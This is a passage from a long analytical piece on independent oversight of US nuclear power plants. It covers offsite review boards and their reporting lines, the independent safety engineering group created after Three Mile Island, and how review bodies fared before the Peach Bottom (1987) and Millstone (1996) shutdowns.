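- Joel Gebbie, the retired chief nuclear officer mentioned earlier, left American Electric Power in 2022. He belongs to the National Accrediting Board for Nuclear Training and once chaired an NEI advisory council.

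Their biographies list no jobs in Palisades' management. All three have run large nuclear organizations or parts of them, so they would be unlikely to accept a vague answer about why a repair took so long. Callan was also interim vice president at the Crane Clean Energy Center in 2025 and supports the boards reviewing its startup, so he can compare one plant's preparations with another's.

Holtec describes the board's members in general terms, as coming from both inside and outside the operating organization. Among other subjects, they review safety culture, significant events and equipment failures, proposed design changes and license amendments, and how well the plant corrects its problems. The board gives its assessment "directly to senior executive leadership". That phrase could refer to several people, and which of them receives the assessment affects what happens to bad news.

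NEI's template leaves a blank for whom the offsite board reports to, and the company must fill in a level of management above the plant manager. A site vice president would qualify and can act quickly, but is responsible for the same plant's output and may have approved the decisions the board criticizes. A chief nuclear officer has authority over every plant in the company and can move money or people between them. Many of the board's findings will still reflect on someone the chief nuclear officer appointed or a budget they set. The chief executive can overrule the chief nuclear officer, but often lacks the technical background to judge a dispute between engineers. Directors are even further from the plant and meet only a few times a year, but they can replace the chief executive.

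The board should probably report routinely to the chief nuclear officer, who can fix most of what it finds, and its chair should have a standing right to speak to the chief executive or the directors. If the chair needs the chief nuclear officer's consent to do so, this route is least likely to work when the finding concerns the chief nuclear officer.

The NRC's 2015 review plan is stricter about the manager who runs the quality assurance program, who must rank at least as high as the highest line manager directly responsible for work that affects quality. The plan also calls for the company to give someone the authority to stop unsatisfactory work, so that cost and schedule do not override safety. NEI's rules for independent review do not give the board this authority.

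### What insiders know and outsiders notice

Insiders know things that do not appear in a reading package. A plant engineer may remember that the last three new pump designs failed in the same way, or that a procedure makes sense only because of a modification from 1994. Outsiders get much of their information from the people whose work they are judging. If they misunderstand it, they can waste the plant's time on a problem that someone solved years ago.

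The 1976 standard favored insiders for one role. It required a person or unit to check that the quality assurance program was working, preferably one that reported to plant management, on the grounds that this usually improved communication about problems. People may well speak more freely to a colleague than to a visiting committee. The standard also required offsite staff to audit this person or unit, which suggests a concern that reporting to plant management could weaken their independence.

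The argument for outsiders is that people stop noticing what they see every day. When a gauge has read slightly high for four years, the operators have an explanation for it, which may be right. A visitor from a plant where the same gauge reads normally will ask about it anyway. The visitor also has less to lose by asking, because the plant manager does not write their appraisal or decide their next job.

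Outside members may still have something to lose by being blunt. The licensee normally chooses and pays them, often as consultants. A retired executive with a good pension can speak bluntly and walk away, but someone who depends on consulting for several nuclear companies has to think about the next contract. They could lose work if they become known for embarrassing clients. They could lose more if they become known for missing a serious problem, but only if the problem comes to light. A fixed term that executives cannot cut short without telling the directors would make it safer for members to be blunt, as would having someone other than the board's main audience choose them.

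An outside member can be independent of the plant and still share the industry's assumptions. If every plant treats a certain kind of leak as routine, a member from another plant may do the same. Davis-Besse in Ohio had an offsite board in the years before workers found severe corrosion in its reactor vessel head in 2002.

On balance, the case for outside members seems strong, as long as they are not the whole board. The plant's onsite committee is already full of people who know the plant well, so a second committee like it would add little. But outsiders need at least one or two company members who can tell them which records to ask for and whether an answer sounds right.

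INPO puts some outside pressure on licensees by evaluating their corporate organizations as well as individual plants. Its evaluators consider independent oversight, among other things. The broad aim is for senior leaders to get a view of a plant's performance that does not come only from the people running it. INPO shares its detailed criteria and evaluation reports mainly with its members. It also helped the NRC prepare the *Tenth National Report* and wrote the report's section on the industry's safety work. An INPO team can tell a chief executive that the company's offsite board is weak, but it is up to the company to strengthen it.

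### A two-day meeting

This example is invented but follows a common pattern. A plant with one reactor has a board of six: three outsiders (one of whom is the chair), two people from headquarters and one from the plant. They meet twice a year for two days each time. This gives them 24 person-days a year, so they have to choose what to review.

About three weeks before the meeting, the plant sends each member a package of audit reports, event reports, the onsite committee's minutes and charts of equipment performance. One outside member, a retired maintenance director, notices that a pump in an emergency cooling system has needed a new seal twice since the last meeting. She asks for the records of every repair to that pump over the past 18 months.

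On the first morning the board splits into subcommittees for operations, maintenance and engineering. (Callan chaired a maintenance subcommittee like this one for the Tennessee Valley Authority's nuclear sites from 2022 to 2025.) The maintenance subcommittee learns that mechanics have replaced the seal five times in 18 months. Each replacement took the pump out of service for 60 hours, and the technical specifications allow 72, so the onsite committee had no violation to investigate.

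In the afternoon the members tour the plant. They find a tray under the pump to catch drips, and a mechanic tells them it has been there since before he was hired. They then interview shift workers and engineers without supervisors in the room. One engineer says he proposed a different seal more than a year ago, but the plant postponed the work twice to keep a refueling shutdown short.

That evening the maintenance member adds up the hours. Five repairs at 60 hours each make 300 hours out of about 13,100 in 18 months, so the pump was unavailable a little over 2 percent of the time. The plant's risk estimates assume 1 percent. Everyone who had checked a repair had correctly found it within the 72-hour limit, but nobody had added the repairs together.

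On the second morning, some members watch the onsite committee at work. The board then meets in private to agree on its findings. The member from the plant argues that the new seal is already in next year's budget and that the issue belongs in a list of minor observations. The outside members want the issue at the front of the report because the plant postponed a repair to a safety system to keep to its schedule. The chair decides to put it first and record the plant member's view beside it. If the chair had sought consensus, the report might have mentioned only "opportunities to improve pump reliability", and the chief nuclear officer would have learned very little from it.

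At the exit meeting that afternoon, the chair presents the findings to the plant manager, the site vice president and the chief nuclear officer. Managers can correct factual errors and ask questions. This is often the most useful hour of the two days, because the chief nuclear officer hears the criticism directly from the people who made it and can immediately ask the plant manager when the problem will be fixed. It is also managers' best chance to persuade the board to soften a finding before it appears in writing.

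NEI's template requires a standing committee to document the results of its meetings but sets no deadline for sending them to anyone. The company would do well to set one, because the plant will have changed by the time a report arrives two months later.

The follow-up rules are weaker for independent review than for audits. Under the template, management must respond to every audit finding, and someone must check and document that any corrective action took place. The rules for independent review do not require management to answer the board. The plant must therefore reply if an auditor finds a missing signature on one of the pump's repair records, but if the board concludes that the plant has been putting schedule ahead of repairs, it may get no formal reply unless the company's own procedures require one.

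A practical remedy is to enter each of the board's findings in the plant's corrective action program, which gives it an owner and a due date. That works for the seal but less well for the postponements, because a manager can close the item by changing a planning procedure and go on making the same choices. The board itself would have to ask at its next meeting which repairs the plant had postponed since the previous meeting, and why.

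## Three Mile Island, 1979, and the independent safety engineering group

At about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically, and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure in its cooling system. The valve stuck open, and reactor water escaped through it for more than two hours. The operators' main gauge showed the water level rising, so they thought the system was too full and cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water. About half of the reactor core melted, though the containment building held in most of the radioactive material.

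Metropolitan Edison, which ran the plant, had both a Plant Operations Review Committee at the site and a General Office Review Board at company level. Even so, the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by John Kemeny, reported in October 1979 that the company's management had no effective checks and balances. It called independent assessment of the plant's general operations "minimal".

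### What the reviews left out

This was partly because much of the plant's everyday work fell outside independent review. According to the Kemeny Commission, the NRC required less review from outside line management than other safety-critical industries normally had, and it required no independent safety assessment of operating procedures. An onsite committee like Peach Bottom's did read procedures, but it belonged to line management. Offsite boards mostly reviewed other subjects, so a poor procedure could stay in use for years without anyone outside line management reading it.

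Unit 2 had several poor procedures. In 1978 Metropolitan Edison revised its procedure for testing certain valves in the emergency feedwater system, the backup water supply for the steam generators. It didn't follow its own rules when it approved the revision, and nobody noticed that the revision violated the technical specifications. On the day of the accident those valves were closed when they should have been open, possibly because of a test two days earlier. The company had also misread an analysis of small leaks from the reactor's designer, Babcock & Wilcox (B&W), and had copied the mistake into the emergency procedure for a loss of reactor water.

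These were document errors of the kind a review committee exists to find. The company was supposed to review each procedure every two years, but it had no plan for doing so, and nobody had reviewed any of the Unit 2 procedures that were more than two years old.

Other problems escaped scrutiny because of how equipment was classified, as later happened at San Onofre. The NRC required quality assurance only for systems classified as "safety-related", which included neither the relief valve nor the condensate polishers. The polishers clean the water returning from the turbine, and the commission thought they had probably started the accident. They had given trouble for 18 months. In November 1978 a mechanic who wanted more light flipped the wrong switch on the polishers' panel and shut down the whole plant. Metropolitan Edison's only response was to fit a guard over the switch.

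Even a board that noticed all this might have had trouble finding the right person to tell. Metropolitan Edison belonged to General Public Utilities (GPU), and the site, the operating company and the parent shared responsibility for management decisions. A GPU service company had final responsibility for the design, but by its own account lacked the staff or expertise for parts of the work. GPU recognized in early 1977 that operations would be better under one organization, but made the change only after the accident. Until then, a finding about the design of Unit 2 could reach an executive at Metropolitan Edison who had no authority to act on it.

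The NRC also commissioned its own inquiry, the Special Inquiry Group, led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin. In January 1980 the group concluded that the main weaknesses in reactor safety were in management, not equipment. That finding supported changing how companies supervised their plants, but it did not establish whether they needed better committees or something else.

### The warning from Davis-Besse

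On September 24, 1977, a relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse in Ohio, another plant with a B&W reactor. Pressure fell while the water level reading rose, and the operators shut off the emergency pumps, much as the crew at Three Mile Island would do 18 months later. But the reactor was running at only about 9 percent of full power. After about 20 minutes the operators realized what had happened and closed a second valve in the same line, and the fuel was not damaged.

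Joseph Kelly, a B&W engineer who had analyzed the event, wrote to colleagues in November 1977 that operators at other plants might make the same mistake. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, the engineer who managed B&W's analysis of emergency cooling, pressed for precise instructions to customers on when their operators could safely turn the pumps off. B&W's customer service department worried, reasonably, that leaving the pumps on might overfill the system, and it referred the question to another group in the company. B&W still had not sent the instructions when the accident happened, 13 months after Dunn's warning. The Kemeny Commission concluded that the warning "fell between the cracks" and could have prevented the accident if B&W had acted on it.

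Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, had raised a similar concern about how operators would respond to a rising water level and falling pressure. B&W received his report in April 1978, took nine months to respond and never told its other customers about it. It also didn't tell them that relief valves had stuck open at B&W plants nine times before the accident.

No plant's review committee was well placed to receive the warning. The committee at Davis-Besse could investigate what had happened there. But under rules like Peach Bottom's, it would have reported to its own company's managers, with no requirement to send its conclusions to Three Mile Island. Dunn's memo was an internal B&W document, so a committee at another company would not have known to ask for it.

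The NRC could have linked events at different plants, because licensees had to send it reports of significant events. But the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the agency had no systematic way of searching those reports for signs of a problem common to many plants. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had criticized the NRC for this in 1978. The NRC could also be slow to act on its own advisers' recommendations. In 1976 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards recommended further study of various possible accidents, including unlikely ones, before Unit 2 began commercial operation. The NRC's staff labeled the matter a "generic issue", and the NRC licensed the plant two years later with the issue still open.

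At Three Mile Island, technical analysts without nuclear backgrounds screened the reports from other plants and had no instructions for doing so. Their summaries sometimes took months to reach the designated people on site, and the person responsible in the training department often took several more months to read them. The department held one two-hour class a year on other plants' experience. A report on Davis-Besse would probably have waited a long time before anybody asked whether the same thing could happen at Three Mile Island.

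Unit 2's own relief valve had already stuck open about a year before the accident. The plant responded by installing a control room light, but the light showed only that the valve had been sent a signal to close, not whether it had closed. This added to the confusion on March 28. Better communication between companies would therefore have fixed only part of the problem, because Three Mile Island also needed someone with the time and knowledge to examine its own experience.

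### From a draft review group to a requirement

In early 1980 the NRC's staff drafted *Criteria for Utility Management and Technical Competence*, which drew on the Kemeny and Rogovin inquiries, among other studies. The draft called for every utility with a nuclear plant to set up an "Onsite Safety Review Group" that would work at the plant but be independent of its staff.

The group would have a core of at least three people and bring in specialists as needed. Together they would need to be competent in eight areas, from plant operations and radiological safety to metallurgy. They would evaluate every procedure important to safe operation for technical adequacy and clarity, which would have closed the gap the Kemeny Commission had found. They would also study operating experience at their own plant and at plants of similar design, and assess changes in key managers and plant organization.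 Any reviewer could also take up other safety matters he or she thought appropriate.

Each month the group would report its work and recommendations to corporate management, with a copy for plant management. Three or four vice presidents would also meet monthly to review the recommendations and make sure the company carried them out where appropriate. This provides stronger follow-up than the Nuclear Energy Institute's later template for offsite boards, which does not require management to respond to the board. One weakness is that the draft suggested including the vice president for power production among them, so an executive responsible for output would help decide which recommendations to pursue.

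The independent safety engineering group, or ISEG, was the version that became a requirement. The NRC set it out in item I.B.1.2 of NUREG-0737, its November 1980 list of changes following the accident.

| | Draft of early 1980 | NUREG-0737, November 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum size | Three people, plus specialists as needed | Five full-time engineers |
| Location | At the plant | At the plant |
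| Reports to | Corporate management, with copies to plant management | A senior technical official offsite, outside the chain of command for power production |
| Role in particular changes | Reviews changes under section 50.59 and proposed license amendments | No responsibility for signing off on work |
| Who must have one | Every utility with a nuclear plant | Applicants for an operating license |

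The group supplemented the two committees. Under NRC guidance on the item, the group's functions were independent of the committees' functions, so a company could not count the engineers' work as committee review.

Technical specifications for a plant labeled "SB 1 & 2", apparently Seabrook in New Hampshire, show how the requirement read as a license condition. The group had to examine how the plant was operating, along with NRC notices, industry advisories and licensees' event reports, for ways to improve safety. It also had to check independently that people were doing plant activities correctly and that human error was as low as practical. Its authority was to make detailed recommendations, for example on procedures and equipment. Like the two committees, it had no power to order a change. (Licensees later moved many of these rules out of their licenses.)

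The requirement applied only to plants that did not yet have an operating license, because the NRC could easily make the group a condition of the license. Its staff left the question of existing plants for later, even though mistakes were already happening at those plants and all the evidence for needing such a group had come from them. A plant that opened in 1985 had to have five engineers looking for safety problems, while an older plant with worse operating practices might have none. Some older plants, including Davis-Besse, did later have a group.

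### What full-time engineers can do

If each engineer works about 220 days a year, a group of five has about 1,100 person-days a year. The offsite board in the earlier example, which met twice a year, had 24. Even after training and paperwork, the engineers would have many times as much time for review as the board did.

Engineers in the independent safety engineering group choose much of their own work. A committee mostly reads what somebody submits, so it may never see a problem that nobody has written up. Engineers on site can look at the control room, compare an instrument reading with the procedure and come back a week later to see whether anything has changed.

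Such a group at Three Mile Island in 1978 would not have seen Dunn's memo, but it would have had plenty of other evidence to work with. Metropolitan Edison's procedures required operators to close a backup valve if the pipe downstream of the relief valve went above 130 degrees Fahrenheit. Before the accident, the pipe had been well above that for weeks, and the backup valve was still open. An engineer checking the plant against the procedure could have found this in an afternoon. The same engineer might have asked what the new control room light measured. Someone else in the group could have read the Davis-Besse event report and asked what Unit 2's operators would do if the water level rose while the pressure fell.

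That last question is harder, and a group of five engineers might not have asked it. But Michelson's report shows that an engineer at a utility could work out the danger without B&W's memos. Michelson needed B&W to act, whereas a group at Three Mile Island could have taken the same concern to its own company, which wrote its own operating procedures and trained its own operators. The managers might not have listened, since the company already tolerated sloppy procedures and a control room where, according to one shift supervisor, at least 52 alarms were always lit.

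After a few years at the plant, though, the engineers may be as used to a hot pipe as the operators are. Having an offsite boss keeps the plant manager from controlling their appraisals and promotions, but it doesn't give them experience of other plants. For that, a company still needs outside members on its offsite board or engineers who have worked elsewhere.

### The duplication objection

A utility executive in 1980 could fairly have asked why the company needed another group when it already had auditors to check the work, engineers to solve technical problems and two committees to review the results. Five more engineers would cost a good deal and would keep asking busy people for records. They might even make the plant less safe if other engineers began to think looking for hazards was no longer their job.

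The NRC draft did create some overlap. It gave the safety review group many of the reviews that the committees already did, so three bodies could have read the same 50.59 evaluation. It also called for a separate offsite technical staff to review abnormal events, equipment malfunctions and problems with plant systems. The final requirement dealt fairly well with the overlap with the committees by keeping the group out of approvals. This also left the group's engineers better placed to say later that a procedure was wrong, because they hadn't signed it.

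The case against relying on quality assurance is stronger, because Three Mile Island already had a quality assurance program. Metropolitan Edison's program met the NRC's requirements on paper but did not cover the relief valve or the polishers. An auditor working from a list of safety-related equipment would have had no reason to look at either. Under the Seabrook wording, the group is to look for ways to improve plant safety and is not restricted to a class of equipment. Under NUREG-0737, the group could work with the quality assurance staff but preferably would not be part of that staff.

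Ordinary engineering staff could do the same technical work, and at a well-run plant some of them surely did, but they are short of time. An engineer who has to get a pump back in service by Friday will usually put off reading about a valve problem at a plant in Ohio, and the manager who set the deadline is unlikely to object. A separate group has time for that reading, provided the company does not move its members to other work whenever the plant falls behind.

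On the whole, the group seems to have been worth its cost for a plant like Three Mile Island. The case for such a group is weaker at a company that already gives its engineers time to study other plants' failures and a way to take concerns past the plant manager. It might get more from five extra engineers by assigning them to fix known problems.

The NRC's staff planned to check after about a year whether the groups were effective. The number of recommendations would be an easy but poor measure, because a group could make fifty suggestions about labels and miss a leaking relief valve. The share that management accepts would also be a poor measure, because engineers can raise it by proposing only what managers already want to do. It would be more useful to examine what the group knew before the plant's most serious events, whom it told and what that person did. But serious events are rare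 and each plant had five engineers in its group, so even a careful reviewer would have had few cases to judge by after one year.

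## Peach Bottom, 1987, and Millstone, 1996: review bodies before two long shutdowns

Peach Bottom in 1987 and Connecticut's Millstone plant in 1996 were in long shutdowns over problems that people at the plants had known about for a long time. Peach Bottom's shutdown lasted about two years, and one of Millstone's three reactors never ran again. Investigators later wrote fairly detailed accounts of who had warned management and how management responded. They wrote much more about auditors, outside evaluators and individual employees than about the plants' review committees.

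### Sleeping operators at Peach Bottom

On March 24, 1987, the NRC's regional office received a tip that control room operators at Peach Bottom had been sleeping on duty. A week later the agency ordered Philadelphia Electric Company to shut down Unit 3 within 36 hours, according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987). Unit 2 was already shut down for refueling.

The tip was correct. NRC staff concluded in *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) that the inattention had been widespread and long-standing, and that every level of plant management knew or should have known about it and had not done enough to stop it. Victor Stello, the NRC's executive director for operations, wrote in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (1988) that operators had sometimes left the control room area unattended.

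The company's own investigators heard worse accounts, some of which Zack Pate, the president of INPO, described in a January 1988 letter to the company's directors that is now in the NRC's public files. At least one person remembered everyone in the control room being asleep at the same time. In another account, a shift crew threw out a quality assurance inspector and laughed about it afterward. These were allegations, and the company had not written an analysis of the roughly seven inches of interview records it had collected. But when the NRC later questioned the operators who still held licenses, each admitted to some form of inattentiveness.

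Contractors exposed the problem. In late 1986 the company had hired six engineers from General Electric, the reactors' designer, to work alongside the shifts and make the operators more professional. According to Pate, the engineers told management what they saw, without result, and then told the NRC.

### What management had already heard

Pate's letter includes a dated list of warnings. The table combines the main ones with those in the NRC's safety evaluation.

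| Date | Who gave the warning | Who received it | What it concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1984 evaluation | INPO | Chief executive and chief operating officer | Declining performance, weak supervision and accountability |
| June 1985 | NRC | The company, at an enforcement conference | An operator apparently asleep on duty |
| January 1986 | INPO | Chief executive and chief operating officer | "Unacceptably low" standards; INPO's lowest rating |
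| April 1986 | INPO's president | Chief executive and chief operating officer, in private | A control rod error, and poor training on similar errors elsewhere |
| June 1986 | NRC | Chief executive | Complacent operators and ineffective management |
| November 1986 | INPO | Company management | A slightly better rating, but many events caused by poor supervision |

Pate wrote after the shutdown and had an interest in showing that INPO had done its job, but he attached letters and notes from 1985 and 1986 that support his account. The company's president, who forwarded Pate's letter to the NRC, also accepted that senior executives had responded inadequately to the problems INPO and the NRC raised.

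Most of these warnings were about standards and attitudes. In the table, only the entry for the 1985 incident mentions sleeping, so an executive could have read the others without guessing how bad the night shifts were. But the warnings gave the company plenty of reason to investigate.

The executives remained defensive even after the shutdown. In September 1987 the chief operating officer told Pate that an outside consultant had found the problems to be unique to the plant and that they did not originate in the corporate organization. The next day, the president of the consulting firm told Pate the opposite, and said he had made this clear to the utility's top two executives weeks earlier. Pate saw the episode as another example of executives who could not or would not face the problem, though he did not accuse either man of lying.

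The first INPO briefing of the company's directors on Pate's list was in August 1987, five months after the shutdown. So for more than two years, INPO seems to have raised its concerns mainly with the two executives whose organization it was criticizing.

### What the two committees knew

Little is on record about what the onsite committee or the company's offsite Nuclear Review Board told management before the shutdown. Pate lists no warning from either, but he was writing a history of INPO's dealings with the company and might not have known about internal warnings. The shutdown order faulted the plant's quality assurance program for failing to identify the problem.

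In 1975 the committee's rules gave a shift superintendent a seat, and the NRC later concluded that shift superintendents had either condoned the sleeping or should have known about it. If the seat still existed in 1987, the committee may have had a member who knew and kept quiet. The rules also required the committee to investigate violations of the technical specifications, which set minimum staffing for the control room. But someone had to report an unstaffed control room first, and the people most likely to know about it were those who had left it unstaffed.

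The offsite board had even less chance of seeing the problem directly. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* reported that much of the misconduct happened on the overnight shift. A board that reads reports and tours the plant during the day would not find a sleeping operator, but it could have asked why INPO had given the plant its lowest rating.

### New oversight before restart

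The company sent the NRC its first recovery plan in August 1987. NRC staff deferred their review because the plan did not explain why the company had been unable to find and fix its own problems. The chief executive and the chief operating officer retired the following March, and the company submitted a revised plan in April.

By the time the NRC published its evaluation in October 1988, the company had made several changes to its oversight:

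- The Nuclear Review Board now had nine members, including three newly added outside consultants. It reported to the executive vice president for nuclear operations and sent copies of its reports to the chief executive.
- A new nuclear committee of the board of directors would have up to four directors who were not employees, along with outside advisers. The review board's chair would meet directly with the committee's chair, and would report to the directors at least once a year.
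- The head of quality assurance also reported to the executive vice president, and his staff would assess how well the plant performed as well as whether it followed written requirements.
- An independent safety engineering group would review operations and check whether managers acted on lessons from other plants.
- A single tracking program would cover commitments to the NRC and INPO and those arising from the company's own review bodies.

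The direct route to the directors was probably the most valuable of these, because the company's executives had done too little about years of warnings. Adding three outsiders to the review board would not by itself have changed that.

The new arrangement was less independent than it looked in one respect. The head of quality assurance also ran the safety engineering group and was one of six company members on the review board, which reviewed his own staff's work. After Three Mile Island, the NRC had preferred to keep such safety engineers out of the quality assurance staff.

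Pate thought the company was adding too much oversight. He thought so many monitors and advisers would suggest that top management didn't trust the new line managers and would make it harder to hold those managers accountable. He pointed out that the operators had resented the General Electric engineers and probably behaved worse because of them.

He had a point about the number of reviewers, since a shift manager who answers to several sets of them may spend more time satisfying them than supervising the crew. The company did drop one of these layers, replacing continuous observation of every shift with random checks once the crews had completed their training. But the General Electric engineers are a poor example for his case, because they were the reason the NRC found out, whatever effect they had on the operators' mood.

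The NRC voted to allow a restart in April 1989. By then the shutdown had cost the company about $250 million, including its share of a $1.25 million fine, then the largest in NRC history, according to the Los Angeles Times. The newspaper's *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed* reported that the agency also announced fines of $500 to $1,000 for 33 present or former operators, the first it had imposed on individual operators.

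### Millstone and its license documents

Northeast Nuclear Energy Company, part of Northeast Utilities, ran three reactors at Millstone. Unit 1 shut down for refueling in November 1995. According to the NRC (1998), the company shut down Unit 2 in February 1996 because debris might block valves in an emergency cooling system, and Unit 3 in March because some containment isolation valves did not meet requirements. Unit 3 stayed shut for more than two years and Unit 2 for more than three, and Unit 1 never restarted, according to *NRC Safety Culture* (2017) by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group often critical of the NRC.

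NRC inspectors found many differences between the plant and its documentation. NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties* (1997) gives dozens of examples.

| Unit | What the license or safety analysis report said | What inspectors found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | With the gas turbine generator, an emergency power source, out of service, the reactor could run for four more days | The reactor ran for longer than that on several occasions |
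| 2 | The screens that keep debris out of emergency cooling water would have openings of 0.187 square inches | Some gaps measured a quarter of an inch by two feet, or six square inches |
| 3 | Switchgear for a backup power supply had a battery rated at 125 ampere-hours | The battery was rated at 80 |
| 3 | Pumphouse fans moved 8,200 cubic feet of air a minute in summer | The calculated flow was 16,500 |

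Some of these discrepancies were dangerous, such as a gap in a screen that could let debris into pumps during an accident. Others, such as a fan that moves extra air, may have been harmless. The NRC said none of the violations had harmed public health or safety.

The wrong descriptions mattered anyway because reviewers relied on them. An engineer doing a 50.59 evaluation compares a proposed change with the plant as described in the safety analysis report. If the report lists a larger battery than the plant has, the engineer could wrongly conclude that the battery can power another piece of equipment. The onsite committee might then read the same report and approve the change.

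### Employees who raised concerns

In January 1996 a company study team reviewed how managers at Millstone had treated employees who tried to tell them about problems. According to NRC's *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight of Northeast Nuclear Energy Company* (1996), the team found that managers tended to punish people who raised safety concerns, did not properly resolve the problems they reported, and were generally unable to admit mistakes. The company's own studies had produced similar findings since 1991.

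An NRC review group looked back over ten years and reached much the same conclusions. Employees had taken an average of 42 allegations a year to the NRC, which suggested they had little faith in the company's own program. Since 1993 the agency had fined the company three times for discriminating against people who spoke up.

Most of the employees' concerns turned out to have little safety significance. A manager who had spent a week looking into a trivial complaint might well have been impatient with the next one. But a few of the concerns did matter, and an employee who had seen a colleague punished had good reason to say nothing. When workers and inspectors began finding many problems in 1996, the NRC took this as a sign that some employees had been reluctant to report them earlier.

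### What Millstone's reviewers missed and what they found

One of the violations in the NRC's notice directly involved Unit 3's onsite committee. In May 1990 a temporary modification removed the automatic start for pumps that supplied cooling water to an area with electrical controls. The procedure told operators to start the pumps by hand if the area overheated, but someone later deleted that instruction.

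Nobody caught this until March 1996. In those six years the operations department carried out about 70 monthly audits of temporary modifications, and the Plant Operations Review Committee had four chances to find the fault during its own reviews. The deletion may have looked harmless on its own, because a reviewer had to remember why the instruction was there to see the danger. The audits could also have missed the danger every time if they only checked whether each temporary modification had the right paperwork.

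The four missed chances in that example are hard to explain by one bad meeting. Judging whether the committee was generally careless, though, would require a sample of its other decisions.

Millstone's other reviewers did find problems, but management was slow to fix them. In October 1994, outside auditors questioned whether calculations for batteries and other equipment were adequate for a complete loss of normal and emergency AC power. A year later, the company's quality assurance staff noted that nobody had dealt with those findings, and the plant's Nuclear Safety Engineering Group reported the same in February 1996. The company still had not corrected the deficiencies in late May, 19 months after the audit.

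In July 1994 company auditors at Millstone found that a procedure had no controls to make sure that staff resolved equipment faults on time. Twenty months later it still had none, and some reports of damaged or faulty equipment had been open since 1988 or 1989. An NRC team concluded that audits and outside reviews had been "generally effective in identifying programmatic weaknesses" but that management had often responded slowly and incompletely. The NRC fined the company $2.1 million, including $1 million for failures to find and correct problems, twice as much as for the engineering errors themselves.

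In July 1996 the company's own Fundamental Cause Assessment Team blamed ineffective leadership at the top, low standards, and weak management and interpersonal skills in the nuclear organization. The NRC's summary of that work does not single out the onsite committees or the nuclear safety assessment board, the company's offsite board. The NRC did say that the company's oversight programs, including quality assurance, had been ineffective. That criticism could include the board, but it does not establish whether the board missed the problems or reported them to executives who did nothing.

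Northeast Utilities' board of trustees also had a nuclear committee, like the one Philadelphia Electric had created after the Peach Bottom shutdown. In May 1996 the committee set up a team to evaluate the nuclear program, but all three Millstone reactors were already shut down.

### The outside oversight the NRC ordered

The NRC issued two orders in 1996 that brought in outside reviewers. The August 14 order covered the plant's design and the company's repairs to its programs, and the October 24 order covered the company's treatment of employees.

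| | August order | October order |
|---|---|---|
| What outsiders checked | Whether the company had found and fixed design problems in selected systems | How the company handled concerns and treated the people who raised them |
| Who chose them | The company hired them, with NRC approval | The company proposed them, with NRC approval |
| Who received their findings | The company and the NRC at the same time | The company and the NRC at the same time, at least every quarter |

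The company agreed to the August order, which required an independent assessment of its corrective programs (NRC, 1996). For Units 1 and 3 it selected Sargent & Lundy, an engineering firm that also had a contract with the NRC, according to a March 1997 NRC letter. Few firms have enough engineers to check a reactor's design, and those that do are likely to have worked for both licensees and the regulator. The outside reviewers were to verify the company's corrective actions independently, in addition to the checks by its own quality assurance staff and managers (NRC, 1998).

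The NRC's October order barred the outside organization from including anyone who had been directly involved in the activities it would oversee. The organization's staff had to have unrestricted access to the site once they met the usual security requirements. The company had to respond to every recommendation, and the public could comment on the oversight plan.

Reporting to the company and the NRC at the same time probably did much to protect the outsiders' independence. The company had hired them, and a firm that wanted more work from it might have been tempted to soften a bad report. But the company could not keep findings from the NRC until the final version suited it. The outsiders also could not replace the company's own program. If an employee brought them a safety concern, they first had to encourage that person to take it to the company, and then to the NRC. If the employee refused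 both, they had to accept the concern and forward it to the NRC.

The outsiders could not stop a restart, but the NRC could. It required the company to start carrying out its plan for handling employee concerns before restarting any unit, and said the units would stay shut until the company showed that its programs worked. A critical report could therefore delay a restart by giving the NRC a reason to withhold approval. The October oversight would continue until the NRC was satisfied, so the company could not end it by declaring the problem solved.

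Other utilities supplied managers too. Nuclear Engineering International reported that PECO Energy, formerly Philadelphia Electric, was to lead the recovery of Unit 3. Marty Bowling, a Virginia Power executive, led the recovery team for Unit 2. He said that ineffective leadership was the root cause, but that replacing the leaders would not be enough because the company also had to repair the management processes they had broken.

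### Who knew, and who listened

The clearest failure at Peach Bottom was that executives did not act on repeated warnings from INPO and the NRC. General Electric engineers also warned management about the operators. There is too little evidence to tell whether the onsite committee and the review board did not know about the operators' conduct or knew and said nothing. The best guess is that some people on or close to the onsite committee knew, and that the review board did not know how bad the conduct was.

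Millstone had all three kinds of failure. The onsite committee reviewed the cooling water change and missed the fault. Some employees probably knew of other problems and didn't report them because they feared punishment. Auditors and safety engineers sent written findings to managers, who left many of the problems uncorrected.

These failures need different remedies. A committee that misses a fault may need members who know the old design, or more time with each package. Employees who are afraid to speak need protection from their managers. None of these remedies would have helped Millstone's auditors, who had already reported the problems. They needed someone above the plant's management to ask why a finding from 1994 was still open in 1996.

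The NRC could have filled that role, but it was slow as well. The General Accounting Office (GAO) studied Millstone and two other troubled plants in a May 1997 report, which EFMR's *Cumulative Effects of Regulation* reproduces in part. The GAO found that the NRC had known about Millstone's problems for years and had relied heavily on licensees' promises to fix such problems. At all three plants, the NRC forced the licensees to correct them only after the licensees had shut down the reactors. After a shutdown, every month of delay cost the licensee money, and it needed the NRC's agreement to restart.

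## Moving the committee rules from the license to the company's quality assurance program

In December 1995, the NRC wrote to all US nuclear plant licensees about moving the rules for their review bodies from their licenses to their quality assurance programs. A company that did this could later change some of the rules without asking the NRC. Members of the public could no longer request a hearing on the changes.

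### Why the rules were in the license

The Atomic Energy Act requires every operating license to include technical specifications. Section 50.36 of the NRC's regulations, which dates from 1968, sets out five categories of content for them. Four concern the reactor and its equipment: safety limits, conditions for operation, tests and design features. The fifth, "administrative controls", covers the organization, procedures, recordkeeping, "review and audit" and reporting needed for safe operation.

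The regulation doesn't specify details such as committee size, as Dorman (1996) pointed out to his fellow NRC project managers in *Administrative Letter (AL) 95-06*. Each license set its own details, which is why Philadelphia Electric's 1975 amendment covered quorums and alternates.

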